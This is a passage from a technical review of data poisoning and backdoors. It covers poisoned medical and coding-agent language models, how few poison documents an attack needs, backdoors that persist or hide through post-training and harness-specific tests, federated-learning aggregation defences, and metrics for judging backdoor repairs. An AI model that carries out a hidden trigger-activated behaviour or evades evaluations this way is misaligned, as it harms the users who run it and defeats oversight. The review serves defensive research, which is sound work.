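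These standard errors don't include variation between fine-tuning runs, which matters for PubMedQA. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7%, so the poisoned drug model, at 61.2%, was only 0.4 points below the lowest-scoring clean model. On MedMCQA, the clean models' scores were much closer together, and the poisoned vaccine model was 2.5 points below the lowest of them.

A hospital that bought the vaccine model would have seen a score of about 70% on MedMCQA and had no particular reason to expect the clean model's 74%. A hospital that had fine-tuned several similar models itself might have questioned the result, but it couldn't have learned from the score that the fault concerned vaccines. The model that ordered unnecessary tests scored higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. A few direct questions about vaccination or MRI scans would have exposed these models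 at once, because the attack needed no trigger.

The attack was also unusually heavy, since Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models in this comparison entirely on poisoned examples. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) studied far smaller doses of medical misinformation, mixed into pretraining data. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, when misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, harmful completions rose by 4.8% and scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

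The supplement by Alber and colleagues lists the prompts in that experiment as plain openings for the model to continue, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "safety" or "risks". An ordinary user might well type these, although the review describes them as adversarial. According to the supplement, the largest medical benchmark had 4,183 questions, but two had only 272 and 265, and the standard error on a test that small can be as much as 3 percentage points. Alber and colleagues had more success checking each answer. According to the review, their filter, which compares a model's statements with a database of medical relationships, caught 91.9% of the harmful responses.

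### How many documents an attacker needs

A poison rate of 0.1% in a training set of 100 billion tokens amounts to 100 million poisoned tokens, or roughly half a million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. If attackers always needed a fixed percentage, larger training sets would protect larger models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdooring a large model takes about the same number of poisoned documents as backdooring a small one. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50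 as a success.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished assistant to make it comply with harmful requests. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's proof that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. A threat model for a language model should therefore include a number of documents as well as a percentage.

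Not every attack works with 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues ran their own attack with 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and the finished agents never wrote the harmful command. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with Souly and colleagues' 1,680, so they used only about an eighth as much poisoned text. But even with 2,500 documents, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues used, the attack success rate was only 1.4% within 32 attempts and 0.07% in one. Writing gibberish is probably easier to learn than writing one exact command. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish at the end of pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to persist through post-training.

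All these models are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and they expect commercial models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable. That is plausible, but it extrapolates from three sizes, and results varied widely between runs. At 1.7B, the ordinary trigger's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random seed. At the same size, the rare trigger averaged 4.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, but succeeded on 20.8% of requests in a separate single run at 0.025%. Commercial developers also often add a training stage on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how it would affect the poison.

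### When clean training does switch off a backdoor

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Hu and colleagues'. They planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples was enough to raise the attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. After preference training on clean data, the ASR was close to zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

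Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection, so the difference may come from how that data related to each backdoor. The collection teaches models to prefer harmless answers, and Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor produced harmful ones. Hu and colleagues' backdoor involved terminal commands, which have little to do with the collection, so training on it was less likely to disturb that backdoor.

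The doses were also very different. The model trained on 90 poisoned examples (2 per cent of 4,500) just before preference training, while Hu and colleagues' models trained on about half a million poisoned documents spread throughout pretraining. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to say why.

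Part of the disagreement may come from how success is measured. Hu and colleagues' rare trigger worked in 1.8% of single attempts at 4B, which many researchers would call near zero, but the figure is 10.5% on their headline measure. This difference can't explain the result for the ordinary trigger, which worked in half of all single attempts. Researchers could settle the matter only by planting the same behaviour at different stages and in different amounts, then applying the same clean training to each model.

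Sanderson and colleagues believe that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their evidence comes from poisoning both the refusal examples and the preference data. In the 1.7B model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data gave 100%. When preference training instead used a separate reward model to score answers, neither attack achieved much alone, but the two together largely succeeded. They call this the single-attacker illusion, because someone who tests each stage separately will underestimate the danger.

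The results show that poisoned preference training can preserve an earlier backdoor. They are weaker evidence that the backdoor lies dormant after *clean* preference training, since the preference data in these tests were also poisoned. In one sequence, Sanderson and colleagues added a clean stage before the poisoned one. That stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison failed to bring it back.

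### Coding agents from strangers

Clean post-training doesn't protect someone who downloads a finished model from an attacker. Many developers download a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of a model's weights, from a public site and run it as a coding agent on their own machines. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can cause such agents to run an attacker's code.

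*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that post, describes an experiment with this kind of supply chain. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models to carry out a harmful action when a trigger appeared in something the agent read. The poisoned fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on coding benchmarks, so the researchers, playing the attacker, briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table shows the ASR and the average score on two benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite (tasks in a terminal) and SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems).

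| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, poisoned, then trained on coding tasks | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, poisoned, then trained on coding tasks | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The final 4B model beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite, so a developer who chose models by that score would have preferred the poisoned one. The 9B model remained 7 points below the original on SWE-bench Verified, a difference with a standard error of about 3 points. Much of its loss came from running out of time. Without the runs that timed out, the gap on SWE-bench Verified shrinks to 1.3 points, and the poisoned model is ahead on TerminalBench-Lite.

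Because the original model is public, a careful customer could have noticed that the 9B model scored lower, but might well have attributed the drop to fine-tuning. Syros and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning small coding models on *clean* data lowered their scores by about five points. To find out whether the poison itself lowers the score, and by how much, we would need to compare the 9B model with a clean model that had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the original lacks.

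Even a tester who knows the trigger can miss the backdoor by testing a coding agent in the wrong *harness*, the software that passes requests to the model and executes its commands. Syros and colleagues built one version of the backdoor that depended on a feature of a particular harness. In the 9B model, it succeeded 95.0% of the time in that harness and never in a different one.

An attacker may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes backdooring a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*), so there is no poisoned dataset to inspect. But the edits leave traces in the weights, and Microsoft found that agents built on the most capable current models can detect them.

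## What happens when the poison arrives through many participants' updates?

In federated learning, participants such as phones, banks and hospitals keep their training data and send the server only updates to the model's weights. Google uses this method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank, a Chinese bank, uses it to predict credit risk. The method helps protect people's privacy, but it also prevents the developer from checking the training examples for poison. The developer can examine only the updates and the shared model, and usually judges the model by its accuracy.

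### A round of federated learning

Training proceeds in rounds, which Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, divide into three steps. The server sends the current weights w to all the participants or to a sample of them. Each participant i trains the model on its own data Dᵢ and sends back an update gᵢ, the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The server then combines the updates into a single update g and changes the shared model:

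w ← w + αg

Here α sets how far the model moves in each round. The formula for g is the *aggregation rule*. The usual one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each participant by its number of training examples:

g = Σ (|Dᵢ| / N) gᵢ

N is the total number of examples, so a participant with 200 of 1,000 examples contributes a fifth of the average.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that one malicious participant can set any average of this type to any value it chooses. If ten participants have equal weight and the attacker wants the result to be U, it sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine updates. The proof assumes that the attacker knows those nine updates, but an attacker who doesn't can still send an update large enough to outweigh them. For example, a participant can plant a backdoor by training on images that contain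 a trigger and then multiplying its update by a large factor. Cao and colleagues call this a scaling attack.

An enormous update is easy to spot. A patient attacker can send small ones instead.

### How small pushes add up

Suppose 100 participants are training a model, and one of its weights is already at its best value. The 90 honest participants have slightly different data, so their updates to this weight are noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 10 malicious participants each send +0.5. That value doesn't look odd, because about 62% of the honest updates are further from zero.

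In each round, the malicious participants shift the average by 10 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.05. Noise in the honest updates shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of √90 / 100, or about 0.095. Over T rounds, the malicious shifts add up to 0.05T, but the standard deviation of the total noise grows only as 0.095√T because positive and negative values largely cancel.

| Rounds | Total malicious push | Typical size of the honest noise |
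|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 20.00 | 1.90 |

This gradual movement is *malicious drift*. In real training, honest participants' data pull the weight back once it leaves its best value. If they pull it back by 1% of its displacement each round, the drift stops where 0.9 × 0.01 × displacement equals 0.05, at about 5.6. If they pull it back by only 0.1%, it stops at about 56.

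*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a general version of this. If the server uses only the current round's updates and keeps no record of what each participant sent before, an attacker can leave the model with an error of at least the order of δσ²/μ, however long training continues. Here δ is the malicious share of participants, σ² is the variance of the honest noise and μ measures how firmly the honest data hold the model in place. The theorem concerns general error, and therefore lost accuracy; the paper treats backdoors as a separate problem. Honest participants probably resist a backdoor less, since their data don't contain the trigger and counteract the backdoor only where it interferes with ordinary answers.

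As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues have each participant send a running average of its updates instead of the latest one. If the participants in the example averaged their last 100 updates, the honest values would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the malicious +0.5 would be five standard deviations from their mean. Karimireddy and colleagues combined this with a limit on how far any one participant can pull the result from the previous round's. On CIFAR-10, with 5 of 25 participants malicious, accuracy under one well-known drift attack was very close to accuracy without attackers.

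The defence works only if the same participants stay malicious and the server can recognise them from round to round. If attackers can swap identities, the theorem applies to every possible rule. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later presented an attack that gets past the defence by using the running average the server sends out.

Drift can also affect a model's explanations, which accuracy doesn't measure. In *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2025), malicious participants used images with skewed colours to poison a federated image classifier. Its predictions hardly changed, but the heat maps showing which parts of an image led to a prediction became less faithful with each training round.

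### Alternatives to averaging

Researchers have proposed many aggregation rules that limit the influence of unusual updates. Suppose seven participants send updates for one weight. Five are honest and send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. Two are malicious and send −10 each, which lowers the plain average of all seven to −2.13.

With the *coordinate-wise median*, the server sorts the values it has received for each weight and takes the middle one, which here is 0.9.

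With the *trimmed mean*, the server also sorts the values for each weight, but it discards the k largest and the k smallest and averages the rest. To be safe, k must be at least the number of malicious participants. With k = 2, the server discards both values of −10 as well as 1.1 and 1.4, and the result is 0.87.

*Krum*, by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates. For each of the n updates, the server adds up the squared distances from that update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious participants the method should tolerate. It then adopts the update with the lowest total and ignores the others. With n = 7 and f = 2, each total covers the three nearest neighbours. The total for 0.9 is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, the lowest of the seven, and the total for −10 is about 233.

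Krum scores each update by its distances to the nearest other updates and leaves out the distant ones. If the server used the distances to all of them, one attacker could send a faraway value to shift the centre of the group, and an accomplice could send the new centre and have it selected. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers among n participants, so a group needs at least seven participants to tolerate two attackers.

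Now suppose the two malicious participants send a modest 0.6 each.

| Rule | Result if they send −10 | Result if they send 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.13 | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 |

All four results in the last column are below the honest average of 1.02, and the plain average is no worse than the others. With Krum, the server picks an honest participant's update of 0.7, but only because the two malicious updates are close to it. If the attackers repeat this in every round, the shortfalls add up and the model drifts.

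The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also work best when honest updates resemble one another. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on a set of digit images in which two classes made up 75% of the images. Even without an attacker, the models trained with the median or Krum learned only those two classes.

Cao and colleagues argue that rules of this kind fail because the server has nothing it can trust. In *FLTrust*, the server collects a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset, which can have as few as 100 examples. In each round it trains the current model on this dataset to get its own update g₀. It then gives each participant a trust score based on the angle between the participant's update and g₀:

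TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, in which case the server ignores the participant. The server rescales the other updates to the length of g₀ and averages them by trust score:

g = Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

An update with a cosine of 0.4 counts twice as much as one with a cosine of 0.2. A participant gains nothing by multiplying its update by a thousand, because the server scales it back down.

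In tests on handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues let 60% of the participants collude in an attack designed around FLTrust. The model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. By contrast, an attack designed around Krum raised the error rate of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%. These error rates measure lost accuracy, so detecting a backdoor would need a separate test.

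### The same steady accuracy in different systems

A shared model whose accuracy stays level while some participants misbehave may be well protected. In *BRFID*, for example, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) simulated three organisations jointly training an intrusion detection system. Each organisation trained 100 decision trees on its own network traffic, and a server combined all 300 by majority vote. One organisation reversed the labels of 20%, 40% or 60% of its training examples, which teaches its trees to confuse attacks with normal traffic. The shared model's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%.

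The 100 poisoned trees can't outvote the 200 honest ones unless more than 50 honest trees also get the answer wrong. The vote should also stop most backdoors from this organisation, because the honest trees have never learned the trigger, but Muallem and colleagues didn't test any backdoors. If the server averaged weights instead of counting votes, the poison would enter the single model that everyone uses, and Muallem and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer.

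The poisoned trees did worse on their own, with accuracies of 99.82%, 97.65% and 84.33% at the three poison rates. A server that tested each organisation's trees separately could have identified the attacker at the two higher rates. (Trees with a backdoor could have passed this test.)

The figure of 84.33% is odd, though, because with two classes, reversing a random 60% of the labels leaves most of them wrong. By symmetry with the result at 40%, the poisoned trees should then have been right only about 2% of the time. The attacker may instead have reversed mainly the labels of attack traffic, but that's hard to tell from one run with no further detail. The 200 honest trees would outvote the poisoned ones either way.

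Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, found equally steady accuracy in systems that accepted every poisoned update. They had 50 participants train a digit classifier. Ten were malicious and labelled every digit as the next one up (3 as 4, 9 as 0). In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten participants, measured how much each update alone changed accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, and compared that change with the median for the round.

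Shrestha and Joshi tested three ways to use these comparisons. In the first, the server weights each update by its score in the current round. In the second, it weights each update by a trust score that also reflects past rounds and the update's direction and size. The third adds a screening step that rejects updates if they score very badly or differ too much from the rest. The table shows averages over five runs, first with moderate differences between the participants' data and then with strong ones.

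| Method | Final accuracy (moderate / strong) | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 72.82 / 79.63% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.47 / 89.40% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Weighting by current score | 98.39 / 96.54% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Weighting by trust | 98.41 / 96.43% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| Trust and screening | 98.37 / 95.25% | 4.2 / 11.5% | 90.3 / 76.9% |

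The trimmed mean probably did badly because the server dropped only the highest and the lowest value, while on average two of the ten participants in a round were malicious.

With moderate differences, the last three methods reached the same accuracy to within 0.04 percentage points. Nobody could tell from accuracy alone that the screening server rejected about 96% of the malicious updates, while the two weighting servers accepted all of them. Low weights were enough to protect accuracy from mislabelled digits. Acceptance still matters if participants earn credit or payment for accepted updates, which Shrestha and Joshi have in mind. It would also matter if an update contained a backdoor, which testing on the 1,000 clean images wouldn't reveal. However, they tested only label flipping.

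Screening lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points when the participants' data differed strongly, because the server also rejected 23% of the honest updates. That drop is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 1.5 points, so five runs aren't enough to measure it precisely.

### Backdoors under plain averaging and FLTrust

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) did test a backdoor in *Federated Art Chase*, measuring both attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. Ten participants spent 50 rounds training the last layer of an image network that had already learned to sort simple sketches into ten classes. Malicious participants added a small white pattern to 20% of their training sketches and labelled them "donut". The ASR is the share of other sketches that the model calls donuts once the pattern is added.

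In a separate label-flipping attack, the malicious participants labelled all their circles as donuts without changing any pixels. The ASR for this attack is the share of ordinary circles that the model classifies as donuts. The two attacks' success rates measure different things, so the table lists them separately.

| Attack | Malicious participants | Plain averaging: clean accuracy | Plain averaging: ASR | FLTrust: clean accuracy | FLTrust: ASR |
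|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% | 97.64% | 0.42% | 97.62% | 0.47% |
| Backdoor | 10% | 97.64% | 0.73% | 97.62% | 0.62% |
| Backdoor | 30% | 97.34% | 21.87% | 97.52% | 1.76% |
| Backdoor | 50% | 97.10% | 31.27% | 97.46% | 4.02% |
| Backdoor | 100% | 96.84% | 54.71% | 96.48% | 50.20% |
| Label flipping | 0% | 97.62% | 0.60% | 97.66% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 10% | 97.64% | 0.60% | 97.64% | 0.60% |
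| Label flipping | 30% | 96.48% | 12.60% | 97.64% | 0.80% |
| Label flipping | 50% | 97.68% | 0.60% | 97.66% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 100% | 87.92% | 97.80% | 88.02% | 97.80% |

Under plain averaging with three malicious participants out of ten, the backdoor worked on more than a fifth of the triggered sketches, while clean accuracy was 0.30 percentage points lower than without an attack, a difference of 15 of the 5,000 test images. Even when every participant was malicious, clean accuracy was only 0.80 points lower.

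Label flipping follows a less regular pattern. It had some effect with three malicious participants and none with five. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose new malicious participants for each run, and the three happened to hold 64% of all the circles, while the five held only 21%. The share of malicious participants can therefore be a poor measure of the amount of poison. When every participant flipped labels, accuracy dropped visibly, by 9.7 points. This is close to the expected drop, because circles are a tenth of the test set and getting 97.8% of them wrong lowers accuracy by 9.8 points.

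FLTrust worked well against the backdoor as long as some participants were honest. With 30% of participants malicious, it reduced the ASR from 21.87% to 1.76% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The server never excluded anyone. Malicious participants received a positive trust score in every round, but it was about half the honest participants' score (0.22 against 0.42), which cut their share of the total weight from 34.3% to 18.2%. The ASR fell much more than the weight did, probably because the server also rescaled every update to the same length.

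When all ten participants were malicious, FLTrust barely helped, and the ASR was 50.20%. The server uses its own clean update to score and rescale the others but doesn't add it to the model unless every score is zero, so it could only divide the weight among poisoned updates. The scores stayed above zero because 80% of each participant's data was clean, so the updates pointed roughly the right way. Cao and colleagues prove, for an idealised learning problem, that FLTrust keeps the model's weights within a bounded distance of the best ones however many participants are malicious, but a model within that distance can evidently still have a backdoor.

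The backdoor was also still growing when the experiment ended. With half the participants malicious, the ASR rose from 3.00% to 4.02% over the last ten rounds under FLTrust, and from 27.31% to 31.27% under plain averaging. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each condition once, and their attackers did not try to evade the defence. Participants could change only the last layer, which makes a backdoor harder to plant than when they train the whole network.

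### Is a large share of malicious participants realistic?

Three malicious participants out of ten may be plausible in a small consortium, but the same share is much less plausible in a system with a billion phones. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that researchers often assume that attackers control a quarter of the participants or more. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, a quarter would mean 250 million phones.

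"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that an attacker could realistically tamper with the data on at most 0.1% of the devices. It puts the limit for model poisoning at 0.01%, because sending arbitrary updates requires breaking into the device itself. It adds that anyone able to take over so many phones could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

The server in such a system also picks only a few participants for each round. If it picks 50 and 0.1% of all devices are malicious, about 5% of rounds include a malicious device. If 0.01% are malicious, about 0.5% of rounds do.

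Shejwalkar and colleagues studied availability attacks, which they call *untargeted* poisoning, rather than backdoors. They did so partly because a provider who doesn't know what accuracy to expect may not notice a small drop.

With simple defences, they found that accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of participants malicious. *Norm bounding*, the defence that takes the least computation, shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit and then averages as usual. At realistic shares of malicious participants, it protected the model about as well as the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates). They also tested slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants sending malicious updates. Accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding.

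Shejwalkar and colleagues' claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is weaker. They report in the introduction that model poisoning by 0.01% of participants lowered accuracy on a set of handwritten characters by 10 points, from 83.4% to 73.4%, but a later section gives the loss as about 2 points. On a set of purchase records, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. They also measure damage by the best accuracy the model reached during training. A single huge update can ruin a plainly averaged model, so a high best score doesn't show that the final model was usable. The provider would have to notice the collapse and go back to a saved copy.

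*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) disputes the reassuring conclusion. It reports that attackers who add many fake participants and push in a consistent direction over many rounds can severely damage accuracy despite the usual defences. Much of the disagreement is therefore about fake participants, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a production system keeps out. They say that a provider who can't do so should fix that before using federated learning.

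Studies differ in more than the share of malicious participants they assume. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, find that researchers also use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attacks and metrics, which makes it hard to compare defences or judge how well they would work in practice.

The dispute over production systems is about lost accuracy, so neither side's figures apply to backdoors. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, one malicious participant in ten raised the backdoor's ASR only from 0.42% to 0.73%, but that participant trained normally for 50 rounds and didn't scale up its update, so the result doesn't rule out a successful attack by 0.1% of participants. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured what backdoors a few determined participants could plant in a large production model over thousands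 of rounds.

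## Which numbers should be reported beside accuracy?

Besides clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR), a tester who has the trigger should report *robust accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the model still gets right. Readers also need the same figures for a matched clean model, trained in the same way on unpoisoned data, to interpret these results. If someone has repaired the model (changed it after training to remove a backdoor), the tester should also report how accuracy changed in each class, because a repair can reduce accuracy sharply in one class while barely changing the average.

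### Why a low ASR is not enough

Suppose T adds the trigger to an image and t is the label the attacker wants. The tester has n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, and m of them belong to classes other than t. The three measures are then

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

ASR = (1/m) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = t]

robust accuracy = (1/m) Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first sum runs over all n images and the other two over the m images outside class t. For a language model, the tester must also state the number of attempts.

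An answer can't be both the true label and the attacker's label, so ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1. The remainder is the share of triggered images that get some third label, which is also wrong. Suppose a carmaker repairs a backdoored classifier and tests it on 400 stop signs with the trigger sticker on. It reads 4 as speed-limit signs, the attacker's label, 240 as stop signs, and 156 as something else, such as "no parking", which also won't make the car stop. The ASR is only 1%, but the robust accuracy is 60%.

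*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) considers a defence that trains a model to stop giving the attacker's label, in a case where the trigger drowns out the rest of the input. If the model's answers then spread evenly over the other classes, the expected share that return to what they were before the attack is (1 − ρ)/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and ρ is the share of inputs that originally had the attacker's label. With ten equally common classes, the defence restores 10% of the answers, and with a hundred, 1%.

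Measurements roughly fit this pattern. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public toolkit and leaderboard, compares 16 defences against 12 attacks. In its results, the sum of ASR and robust accuracy was closest to 1 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and fell further below 1 as the number of classes increased, from GTSRB (German road signs, 43 classes) to CIFAR-100 (100 classes) to Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

Some of that shortfall comes from ordinary errors, not backdoors. An unpoisoned network gets only 57.81% of Tiny ImageNet right, so even a perfect repair would leave accuracy about 42 points short. Testers should therefore compare robust accuracy with the model's clean accuracy, not with 100%. Ordinary errors can't explain the whole ordering, though, because the same network does better on GTSRB (98.11%) than on CIFAR-10 (93.65%).

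*BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for that comparison from tests of defences that try to clean each image before it reaches the model. One of these, ZIP, scrambles the image to destroy any trigger and then reconstructs it with an image generator. Against one trigger on CIFAR-100, ZIP reduced the ASR from 99.96% to 0.86%, but the model classified only 34.19% of the triggered images correctly. ZIP also lowered clean accuracy from 57.64% to 43.82%, so most of the damage was not specific to the trigger.

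Li and colleagues' own defence, BDFirewall, did better, but it had trouble with a trigger that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 1.95%, clean accuracy 87.78% and robust accuracy 74.71%. The trigger therefore still lowered accuracy by 13 points, although the attacker almost never got the intended label. They attribute this to the trigger spoiling the image and to detail lost in reconstruction.

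### The ASR of a model that nobody attacked

An unpoisoned model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake, so its attack success rate (ASR) is rarely zero. Dey and Islam (2026) call this rate the *clean-label floor* in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They studied an attack on CIFAR-10 that changes 3% of the training labels and none of the images. The attack aims to make the model assign one chosen class to images of another, the source class, when they contain the trigger. To measure the floor, Dey and Islam trained the same network on correct labels and gave it 1,000 test images of the source class with the trigger added.

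| Attack | ASR of clean model | ASR of poisoned model | ASR after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks labelled as deer | 0.1% | 99.73% | 0.20% |
| Dogs labelled as cats | 6.1% | 94.67% | 24.30% |

The clean model misclassified one in a thousand triggered trucks as a deer, but 61 in a thousand triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. The defence deleted suspicious training examples and retrained the network. Afterwards, the network still misclassified 0.20% of triggered trucks, one image more than the clean model did, so there is no sign that the backdoor remains for trucks. It also misclassified about 24% of triggered dogs, about 18 points above the clean model's rate, so the backdoor clearly still works on some dog images. Dey and Islam used one dataset and one type of network, so other testers have to measure the clean model's rates for their own setup.

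The floor also matters when people set a pass mark. *Pick your Poison* counts a model as repaired if its ASR is 5% or less. Applied to dogs and cats alone, that rule would fail a model that nobody had poisoned. (The floor is usually lower when the tester averages over all source classes, since most of them are harder to confuse with the target.)

The comparison model has to be completely clean. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) built nearly clean "twins" of poisoned CIFAR-10 models. Because BackdoorBench's software doesn't accept a poison rate of zero, most of the twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images. The twins they accepted as controls had an ASR of 0.6% to 4.5%. But with a trigger that blends a second picture into the image, ten poisoned images among 50,000 were enough to raise the twin's ASR to between 11% and 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for models trained without the trigger.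 A tester who used the twin's ASR as the baseline would have missed a good part of a real backdoor's effect.

### Two ways to combine accuracy and ASR

Defences usually trade some accuracy for a lower ASR, so one way to rank them is to fix how much accuracy the defender may lose. *Pick your Poison* allows 2 percentage points and records the lowest ASR a defence reaches within that limit. If the model starts at 95%, the tester stops the repair once accuracy drops below 93%. The limit rules out resetting the model's weights, which, as *Pick your Poison* points out, removes the backdoor but leaves the model useless.

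Whether a repair counts as successful depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. *Pick your Poison* found that fully repairing CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, often lowered accuracy by more than 2 points and sometimes by as many as 8. Those repairs would pass an 8-point limit but fail a 2-point one. The paper therefore also plots ASR against accuracy as the repair proceeds, so that users can choose their own trade-off.

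The other way is to put both changes into one formula. *BackdoorBench* uses the *defense effectiveness rate* (DER):

DER = [max(0, ASR before − ASR after) − max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after) + 1] / 2

DER runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. *BackdoorBench* adds a companion, the *robust improvement rate* (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

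RIR = [max(0, robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) − max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after) + 1] / 2

The following example shows how the rankings differ for four models that classify images into ten equally common classes. Model A is undefended, with 95% accuracy and a 98% ASR. Model B gives every image the same label, which isn't the attacker's. Models C and D come from two real repair attempts, but their robust accuracy figures are plausible assumed values.

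| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR | Within 2 points of A's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, undefended | 95% | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| B, one constant answer | 10% | 0% | 11% | 0.57 | 0.12 | No |
| C | 94.5% | 40% | 57% | 0.79 | 0.77 | Yes |
| D | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.62 | No |

For C, DER is (0.58 − 0.005 + 1)/2, or about 0.79. For D, it is (0.98 − 0.35 + 1)/2, or about 0.82. D scores higher despite losing 35 points of accuracy and now misclassifying two in five clean images. Even B, which has learned nothing, scores higher than the undefended model.

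RIR ranks C first because a model that misclassifies clean images also misclassifies triggered ones. But it can't distinguish C from a model with the same accuracy and robust accuracy and an ASR of zero, which would be much safer. The 2-point limit also selects C, even though an ASR of 40% is far too high to count as a repair. The limit would also reject a model with 92.9% accuracy and an ASR of zero for missing the cutoff by 0.1 points, although almost anyone would choose that model over C.

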